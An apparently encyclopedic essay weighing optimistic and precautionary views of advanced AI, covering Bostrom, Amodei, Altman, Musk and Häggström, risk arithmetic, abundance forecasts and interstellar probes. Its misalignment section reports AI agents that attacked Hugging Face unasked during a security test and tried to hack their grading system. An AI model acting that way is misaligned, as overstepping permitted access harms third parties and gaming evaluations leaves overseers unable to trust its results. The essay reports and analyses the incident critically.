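# Optimistic and precautionary views of the long-run future with advanced AI

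## What the optimistic and precautionary views disagree about

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to eventually outdo humans at almost every kind of mental work. Some look forward mainly to the benefits: cheap and plentiful goods, cures for most diseases, much longer lives and eventually settlement around other stars. Others hold that the first task is to avoid irreversible disasters. The two views overlap, because a person who expects a vast and happy future has a strong reason not to risk losing it.

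Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped to found the study of AI risk, has recently argued for accepting a good deal of that risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from chemistry to law to programming, to risky heart surgery. Without surgery, a patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that slowly climbs. He may die during the operation, but if he survives he gains many healthy years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

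Bostrom rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. He attributes it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and to Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, whose 2023 article called superintelligence riskier than the game. A roulette player can avoid the danger by putting the gun down, but a heart patient who refuses surgery dies anyway. Bostrom is right that nobody alive today has a safe baseline to return to. But the disease in his analogy kills individuals without ending the species, because new people are born. A failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone at once and prevent all later generations from existing. A patient also consents to the operation, whereas humanity has not consented to the launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström raises both objections in *Full speed ahead!*.

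The choice is a practical one because AI now helps to build AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly double their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Both figures are uncertain. METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The models are also weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue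 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI does far worse on real work than benchmark trends suggest, though he calls its abilities impressive.

Public debate mixes four questions: how good the future with advanced AI could be, how likely a catastrophe is, how fast to develop AI, and who decides. Bostrom and Häggström show why it is useful to separate them. Häggström thinks the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that does what it should. He also reads Bostrom as still believing that AI could well cause human extinction. They therefore have similar views of the promise and the danger, but Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion about speed abhorrent.

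### How good the future could be, and for whom

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we should judge choices by how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so preventing their existence can be a great loss. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by fifty years would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 5. Most adults alive today would die before the benefits arrived, so on a person-affecting view the delay may not be worthwhile. On an impersonal view it almost certainly would be, because it would make it more likely that future generations exist.

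Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the person-affecting view. His 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view, provided they make extinction less likely. In a note to the online version of the new paper, he says that he left the impersonal analysis for future work which "might never get done", and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström does not accept this as an excuse, because he thinks an author is responsible for which half of a problem he publishes. That seems a little harsh, since the paper's subtitle limits its scope to "Existing People". Still, the impersonal analysis could reverse the answer, so anyone who cites the surgery analogy as advice to humanity needs to include it.

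A larger estimate of the benefits of advanced AI can support either haste or caution, depending on whose lives are counted. It gives an ill or elderly person who counts only the living a reason to hurry, but for someone who also counts the unborn, it means that failure would mean losing more.

### How likely a catastrophe is

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of what the future could have been. The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered.

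Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. Past dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or the dictator died. A dictatorship policed by machines, and perhaps ruled by one, might have neither weakness. If such a regime were bad enough, its lock-in would be an existential catastrophe even though most people survived.

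Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the best-known recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. They hurt no one and did little damage, but he believes that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic harm. Alignment alone would not remove the danger, because a system that obeys its user can still help that user build a biological weapon.

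Estimates of the danger differ enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain and want a worldwide ban. Elon Musk, who runs the AI and rocket company SpaceX, keeps to an earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humanity will be destroyed, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He has an obvious interest in believing that a careful company can make the technology safe, but a percentage still means little until its author says what developers and governments will do in the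 meantime.

### How fast to go

Judging arguments about speed requires adding up danger over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of survival is e to the power of minus this sum. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the sum over a year is 0.12, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. If the hazard stays the same for ten years, the sum reaches 1.2 and the chance of survival drops to about 30 percent, even though the danger in any single month looks tolerable.

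State risk builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear war is the usual example, since each year with large arsenals on alert adds to the risk. Transition risk, which some authors call step risk, comes from moving to a new level of technology. The first launch of a superintelligence might carry a large transition risk, and its size would depend on how well the makers had prepared. In the surgery analogy, the untreated disease is the state risk and the operation is the transition risk. Operating sooner shortens our exposure to the disease, and waiting helps only if the surgeons get better in the meantime.

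People who share the same fears disagree in large part about whether extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He argues that today's models are a rich source of evidence, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it for good, to give safety work time. He asks for this even though he expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first.

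Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the proposal but thinks it falls well short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long a slowdown is needed. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough.

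Musk's record shows that a person's view of AI's dangers can be a poor guide to how fast he wants it developed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. In the summer of 2026 he told The Economist, in *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that he had decided to look on the bright side. He also said that progress had become so fast that he could not stop it if he wanted to, a remark also reported in MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. He said he probably wouldn't press a stop button if he had one, because he thought abundance for everyone was the likeliest outcome. In September he called Amodei "right" to ask for a slower pace, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. He added that research was unlikely to slow,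 though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

His argument about the button is weaker than it sounds, because a gamble isn't justified just because a good outcome is the most likely one. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, also usually ends well, and the chance of death is about 17 percent, within Musk's range of 10 to 20 percent. Justifying the gamble also requires something like Bostrom's premise that refusing it is deadly too, or a belief that somebody else will take it regardless.

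### Who decides

Bostrom's patient makes a choice about his own life, but humanity is not a single patient. Bostrom himself points out that people who are old, sick or poor stand to gain more from an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so any date benefits some people at the expense of others. He also worries about who would hold the power to delay. If healthy, middle-aged people always made the decision, each generation of them might find it prudent to wait a few more decades, and the launch would never happen.

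Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks AI builders should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand. He offers no survey to support this, and people's answers might change with their age and health. But if he is right, we cannot infer what people would choose from a calculation of expected years of life.

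Other answers give the public a smaller role. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" and lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. Musk would let leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, spend a week or two inspecting each other's new models before release and report any dangers to both governments. That might catch a dangerous model, but the companies would still decide whether to build it. They already hold much of the power. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and most public knowledge of the technology's risks has also come from the companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out.

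## The case for abundance through AI

Many arguments for building advanced AI soon start from the deaths that happen without it. Bostrom cites a rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent most of these deaths, tens of millions more people could die if it were built a year later. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom told Wired that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as every earlier generation has. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a form of murder to hold back AI that could have prevented a death.

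A death that an earlier cure would have prevented is as bad as any other, so delaying a cure harms people. But this is a strong argument against delaying AI only if AI would deliver cures reasonably soon. People who make this argument usually also expect abundance, a state in which AI and robots make most goods, services and medical care cheap and plentiful for everyone.

### Why Amodei expects a century of medicine in a decade

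Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most careful version of the case. Amodei writes that he dwells on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after it exists. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

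Amodei does not expect such a system to transform the world overnight, because progress depends on more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and even a very intelligent system cannot break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow progress greatly at first and less over time, for example if AI finds ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

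He thinks biology would still speed up greatly, because a few discoveries drive most of its progress. His examples include mRNA vaccines, genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. If a shortage of insight caused such delays, millions of expert researchers might make these discoveries at ten times the present rate, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

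The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it seems because it was chosen with hindsight. Many other neglected ideas would have failed, and an AI in 1990 would have had to distinguish CRISPR from them, largely by experiment.

Slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. If a share f of a project's time goes to experiments that cannot be sped up, the project can go at most 1/f times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If experiments take half the time, AI can at most double the speed, and a tenfold gain requires that they take a tenth or less. Amodei answers that most big discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. Each would still take years, but far more would finish in the same decade. He is still "very skeptical" that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results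 of others.

Clinical trials look like the worst bottleneck, but Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to find out whether it is worth taking. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks other very effective treatments could move about as fast. This argument is fair for an infection that strikes within weeks but weaker for ageing, where even a perfect drug might need decades to show its full effect. Amodei recognises this and hopes scientists will find reliable biological markers of ageing, which would show early whether a treatment works.

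On this basis he expects AI to help prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, cure most genetic disease and prevent Alzheimer's, though it may not repair brains that Alzheimer's has already damaged. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, but that figure goes beyond his evidence. He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and concludes that ordinary science would eliminate most cancer this century. But a hundred years of 2 percent declines would leave 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, of today's death rate. A 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years at that pace.

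His boldest medical forecast is that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so he considers another doubling "on trend". But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, which does not slow ageing. Drugs that already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent are better evidence for his forecast.

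Bostrom calculates that if people stopped ageing and kept the death rate of healthy adults in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). The figure estimates the benefit of a cure for ageing and is not evidence that AI could find one. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) points out that neither his paper nor his interview about it offers clinical evidence that such long lives are achievable.

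Amodei's best existing example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It succeeded where decades of physical modelling had not. But AlphaFold does one narrow job, as he says, while his forecast depends on a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and decides which experiments to run. The useless tests that models designed for METR concern AI research rather than biology, but they suggest that the models still lacked the judgment a virtual biologist would need. By Amodei's definition, his 5 to 10 years have therefore probably not started.

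### Mental health, poverty and government

Amodei extends the argument to the brain. He guesses that ordinary science would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century, so AI might do it in 5 to 10 years. He expects help from new drugs, tools that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, and better therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. Research on artificial neural networks could also help, since scientists can experiment on them without cutting into an animal's brain. He lists depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress among the illnesses that could become very treatable, though he admits he is no expert in psychiatry. He is less sure about psychopathy, which may involve differences in the structure of the brain. These forecasts are more speculative than his forecast for infections, because doctors usually know which microbe causes an infection but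 understand the causes of depression far less well.

Dario Amodei worries more about poverty than about finding cures, because a cure helps only the people it reaches. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Health campaigns have wiped out smallpox, and a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than treatment for every new infection.

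His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10 percent in the late twentieth century. Ignoring population growth, a GDP of $2,000 per person growing at 20 percent a year would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level when he wrote. He says this will not happen by default, because corruption and weak institutions are obstacles and some people may refuse the new technology altogether.

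Amodei is least confident about government. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". AI makes propaganda and surveillance more effective, so it could help dictators at least as much as dissidents. He hopes that, if democracies stay ahead, AI could help courts apply the law evenly and help citizens get the public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

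His confidence falls as success depends less on discovery and more on what people and governments do. This matters for the promise of abundance for everyone, which requires both discovery and action by people and governments.

### Cheap intelligence, free markets and robots

In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. His argument relies on machines that help to make more machines. AI would speed up AI research, and its earnings would pay for more data centres. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but those robots could then mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Once machines also build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence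 to fall close to the cost of electricity.

This mechanism is real and could be powerful, because ten doublings would turn a million robots into about a billion. But the pace depends on the doubling time, which Altman doesn't give. Reaching a billion would take ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, and fifty if it doubled every five years.

Altman and Amodei also disagree about how much intelligence can achieve. Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "we can theoretically have anything else", and mentions good governance only in brackets. He imagines we might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. But Amodei uses high-energy physics as his example of a science that lacks data, where even a superintelligence might have to wait for a bigger accelerator. Amodei's argument is stronger, because intelligence alone is not enough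 to determine which of several consistent theories is true.

Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) describes Andreessen's vision as a world of 50 billion people, about six times today's population, settling other planets. In VentureBeat's summary, he believes that free markets power technological progress and that progress invariably improves society. Markets often make new things cheap. Amodei notes that mobile phones began as a luxury and later spread through sub-Saharan Africa without any need for charity. But a company earns little by developing a drug for people who cannot pay for it, so "invariably" is too strong.

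Musk has made the largest promises. In an interview released in September 2026, he predicted a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade and said that anyone who wanted a castle could have robots build one (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*). Three days later, at the White House, he said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he gets himself (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). By November, he was saying that superintelligence could make a castle "as a side project" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*).

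Musk estimates that a robot could be five times as productive as a person, because it works faster and needs no rest, so 20 to 30 million robots could match the output of everyone now working in the United States, according to *马斯克描绘 AI 时代的“童话* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The arithmetic roughly works, since the country has about 160 million workers. Making the robots is the hard part, and Fore notes that Musk keeps pushing back his dates and that Tesla has had trouble developing its own humanoid robot, Optimus.

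Musk says much less about how everyone would share in this wealth. He predicts a "universal high income", and in April 2026 he suggested that the US government pay it by cheque, according to Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026). He thinks this need not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the government increased the supply of money. This reasoning is sound up to a point. If money changes hands at a steady rate, prices depend on the amount of money divided by the amount of goods. If output doubled and the money supply stayed the same, prices would halve, so a government could print some money without pushing prices above their old level.

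But printing money would not raise nearly enough. Suppose the money a government has issued equals a fifth of a year's output, and output grows by 30 percent. The government could then issue 30 percent more money at stable prices, which would buy about 5 percent of the new output. A high income for everyone would need a much larger share, so governments would have to tax the owners of the machines or own some machines themselves. Musk told The Economist he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax". When its editor pressed him on how the economy would change, he offered little beyond deflation and printing money, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* adds that it is unclear how governments would fund the payments, set their size or distribute them.

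He also expects money to become meaningless within ten years, which conflicts with his plan, because a cheque is useful only while money buys something. In October 2026 he called saving for the distant future "pointless". That is poor advice even for someone who thinks his forecast is likely, because a person who saves unnecessarily misses a few holidays, while a person without savings may be poor in old age if abundance does not arrive.

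Amodei, Altman, Andreessen and Musk all run or finance companies that would profit from the future they describe. Amodei admits that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". Readers are therefore safer judging these forecasts by the mechanisms behind them than by how confident the forecasters sound.

### Life without needed work

Many people fear that even with abundance, life would be empty if nobody needed their work. On a New York Times podcast, Bostrom answered that young children don't work for a living and seem to have a good life, as do retired people with enough money and good health. The AI Philosopher replies in *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* that this would make us all freeloaders. Children can play because adults work to support them, and their parents expect them to contribute one day.

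Part of this objection disappears if machines do the work. A freeloader wrongs the people who have to do his share, but if robots that feel nothing grow the food, he wrongs nobody. He may still miss being needed, and Bostrom accepts that this would be a real loss. Many people base their self-esteem on providing for a family or having useful skills, he said in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, and an AI that surpassed us at everything would take that away.

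Amodei points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this hardly seems to bother them. He enjoys swimming and cycling up mountains although others do it better, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This is convincing about hobbies, but a nurse whose patients would recover just as well without her has lost something that a slow cyclist has not. Altman's view that people care about other people and not very much about machines is a better answer for her, because it suggests her patients may still want a human nurse. Musk seems to expect otherwise, since he lists childcare, teaching and looking after elderly parents among the jobs robots could do.

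In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that technology could make much of our leisure pointless as well as our jobs. There is less reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, and less reason to bring up your own children if a robot would do it better. But he argues that life could still contain great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball into a hole using only clubs.

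Other purposes would survive because they depend on particular people. If a grandmother wants her own grandson to sing at her birthday, no machine can do it for him. This seems to be Bostrom's strongest answer, because it leaves people with things to do that somebody else wants. It is hard to know whether that would satisfy a surgeon who is used to saving lives, since no whole society has ever lived this way.

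### Status goods

Some things would stay scarce however productive robots became. Economists call them positional goods, or status goods, because their value depends on how one person's share compares with everyone else's. If every house on a street doubles in size, each is still as large or small relative to its neighbours as before. Robots might build a castle for everyone who asks, but the number of hilltop sites overlooking a bay would still be limited.

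Economic growth does not ease this kind of competition. Suppose ten families want the same seafront plot, and the richest wins it with a bid of $1 million. If all their incomes rise tenfold, the richest can bid $10 million, and the other nine still go without. Society would still need some way to decide who gets the plot, which is one reason to doubt that money will become meaningless. Majority control of a company is also limited to one person, however much the economy produces. Musk himself holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX so that he can keep the company working towards a colony on Mars, according to The Economist.

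Status goods therefore limit how much satisfaction greater wealth can bring, although they would also leave people with something to strive for. Status goods do not weaken the medical case, because a cure for Alzheimer's is worth just as much to a patient when everyone else can have it too.

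## The case for expanding into space

Many people expect advanced AI to lead to expansion into space, because the robots that would make goods cheap on Earth could also work in places where people cannot live. A crew bound for another star would need air, food and protection from radiation for decades or centuries, while a machine needs only energy and spare parts and can lie dormant for most of the trip. The machine would also need to make its own decisions, because a radio message from even the nearest star takes more than four years to reach Earth, and the reply takes just as long.

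Advocates of expanding into space usually have in mind a self-replicating probe, an uncrewed spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. If the number of probes doubled with each round of copying, one probe would become about 275 billion after 38 rounds, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way.

### What expansion would be for

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues for expanding to other stars because they have room for more people and, if every human life is good, more lives are better. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) assumes ten billion people per star, so the ten trillion or so stars of our local supercluster could support about 10^23 people. On the impersonal view, this is a strong reason to expand, but on a person-affecting view it is no reason, because nobody is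 worse off for never having been born.

Expansion could also let civilisation last longer. Toby Ord (2021) points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* that Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in about a billion years, whereas the smallest stars burn for trillions. But a billion years is about 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, so this is a reason to leave eventually rather than soon. Some people also hope that a civilisation spread over many worlds would be harder to destroy.

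Ellery adds that self-replicating probes would bring knowledge, since they could explore the whole galaxy. Probes could also be sent beyond it, but not all of them could report back. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates that a probe sent to a galaxy now more than about 8.2 billion light years away could never get a report to Earth, because the space in between would expand too fast.

Expansion might happen even if most people had no interest in it. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose plan for reaching other galaxies appears below, expect that a few enthusiasts, religious groups or fugitives would want to go once it became cheap. A government that feared what they might do in space could send its own probes first. A forecast of expansion therefore does not depend on everyone sharing Ellery's values.

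### How long growth could continue on Earth

Growth in energy use is another common argument for leaving Earth. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts, and the Sun emits about 3.8×10^26 watts, which is 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches the Sun's whole output after ln(19 trillion) / ln(1 + g) years. That takes about 1,340 years at 2.3 percent annual growth, which is close to the average since the 1960s, and about 170 years at 20 percent.

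Earth would become unusable long before then. At 2.3 percent growth, after about 400 years we would need all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Other sources, such as nuclear fusion, would not help for long, because nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. The formulas in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) imply that this heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after about 440 years.

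Nachtrieb and Smith also consider energy use growing by 15 percent a year, the recent rate for data centres, and find that it would take up the Sun's entire output in about 200 years. But they put AI's share of the world's electricity at only 1.5 percent in 2024, and small industries often grow at rates that large ones cannot sustain. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if people believed the forecast.

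Expanding to other stars would not sustain such growth for long either. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, the volume of settled space has to grow as fast, so its radius has to grow at a third of that rate. Less than 500 years after we had used up the Sun's output, the radius would reach about 130 light years, and the edge would then have to move faster than light. Exponential growth in energy use must therefore end, with or without expansion.

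### Eternity in six hours

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to imitate anything that happens in nature, including self-copying, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Part of their power would throw rock into space, where factories would turn half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. On the paper's assumptions about efficiency, the first square kilometre would lift enough material in five years to make about 670 more. Six such cycles, or 30 years, would be enough to surround the Sun. This fits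 the paper's own result that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Engineers call the resulting cloud of collectors a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

This calculation covers only energy. The mines, launchers and factories would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years, with almost no human help.

Magnetic guns or lasers would then use the swarm's power to launch the probes, which would fly straight to their target galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. Each would carry a replicator, the part that copies itself, which would weigh 30 grams including its AI and mechanical arms. Dust is the main danger on the way. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, compared with two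 at lower speeds.

The probe would have to carry the fuel it needs to brake on arrival. The ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterward is e^(artanh(v)/u), where v is its speed and u the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. For a nuclear fission rocket u is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes a ratio of about a million to one. A 30-gram replicator would need a 31-tonne probe, which the paper rounds up to 35.

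| Speed (percent of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion probes. After landing, perhaps on an asteroid, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three rounds of copying would be enough to reach nearly every star.

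The Sun's output, Mercury's gravity and the rocket equation are well established. Solar panels, magnetic launchers and fission reactors exist, but nobody has used them on anything like this scale. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06 percent of the speed of light, and it needed the Sun's gravity to do so. Nobody has flown a fusion or antimatter rocket, made electronics that last a billion years, or built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock.

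### Whether anyone could build the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rockets and dust as the weakest parts of the design, and they seem right to worry. A chain reaction in uranium needs several hundred grams of fuel even in ideal conditions, but the fission probe has to keep burning fuel until it weighs only 30 grams. When it weighed one kilogram, it would still be travelling at about 14 percent of the speed of light, with no working reactor to stop it.

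A heavier replicator would solve this problem, but the fleet would need too much uranium. The authors take 500 tonnes as an upper limit, based on a design from 1980, and calculate that the swarm could launch a fission fleet carrying replicators of that mass in 938 years. Each probe would weigh more than half a billion tonnes, and the fleet would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury contains. If anyone could make a replicator of a few kilograms, it might avoid both problems.

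The dust calculation assumes that a probe's front measures only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe of solid uranium that thin would be about 18 kilometres long. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much dust, reaching a galaxy at the greatest distance would take about 700 trillion of the fastest probes instead of 40.

The plan leaves out some technologies that could help. A lightweight shield flying ahead of the probe could absorb the dust. A magnetic sail could slow the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, which would save most of the fuel. Either could make the plan workable, but nobody has tested them at such speeds.

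The replicator is harder to judge. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so small self-copying machines are clearly possible. But an acorn grows in soil and air that other living things have prepared, while a replicator on a bare asteroid would have to make or bring everything it needed, including computer chips and rocket engines.

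Ellery thinks humanity could develop self-replicating machines in the near future, though he mainly cites his own earlier papers for this. His 2025 paper argues that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base and that a probe could build a simple nuclear reactor from lunar material. He doubts that today's language models could run such a probe, because they have not learned by sensing and moving through the physical world, and he prefers to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. This work makes the problem more concrete, but a plan for a lunar reactor is still far from a machine that can make the reactor, its own chips and the tools for both.

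If expansion is easy, other civilisations should have reached us by now, so their absence is also a reason for doubt. This problem, known as the Fermi paradox, is harder to solve if probes can cross between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. They reply that a technological limit could explain the absence only if it stopped every species in all those galaxies. A physical limit would do that, for example if no machine could survive the crossing. The lack of visitors is therefore some evidence that the plan would not work, although it would also make sense if intelligent life were extremely rare.

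### How much is still within reach

Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for everything we could still influence. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal leaving Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. He estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe. His figure is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because light travels faster than their probes and partly because he counts more galaxies in the same volume.

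The radius of the region within our reach shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose us about 0.02 percent of the galaxies now within reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would still be within reach.

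He concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay reduces the number of galaxies humanity's probes could reach by one part in 5 billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that humanity survives to launch them by a larger proportion. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise held that the proportion of galaxies lost matters more than the number. This reasoning is sound for anyone who values galaxies equally, even though each lost galaxy could have supported a huge number of lives, as Bostrom stresses in his "astronomical waste" argument.

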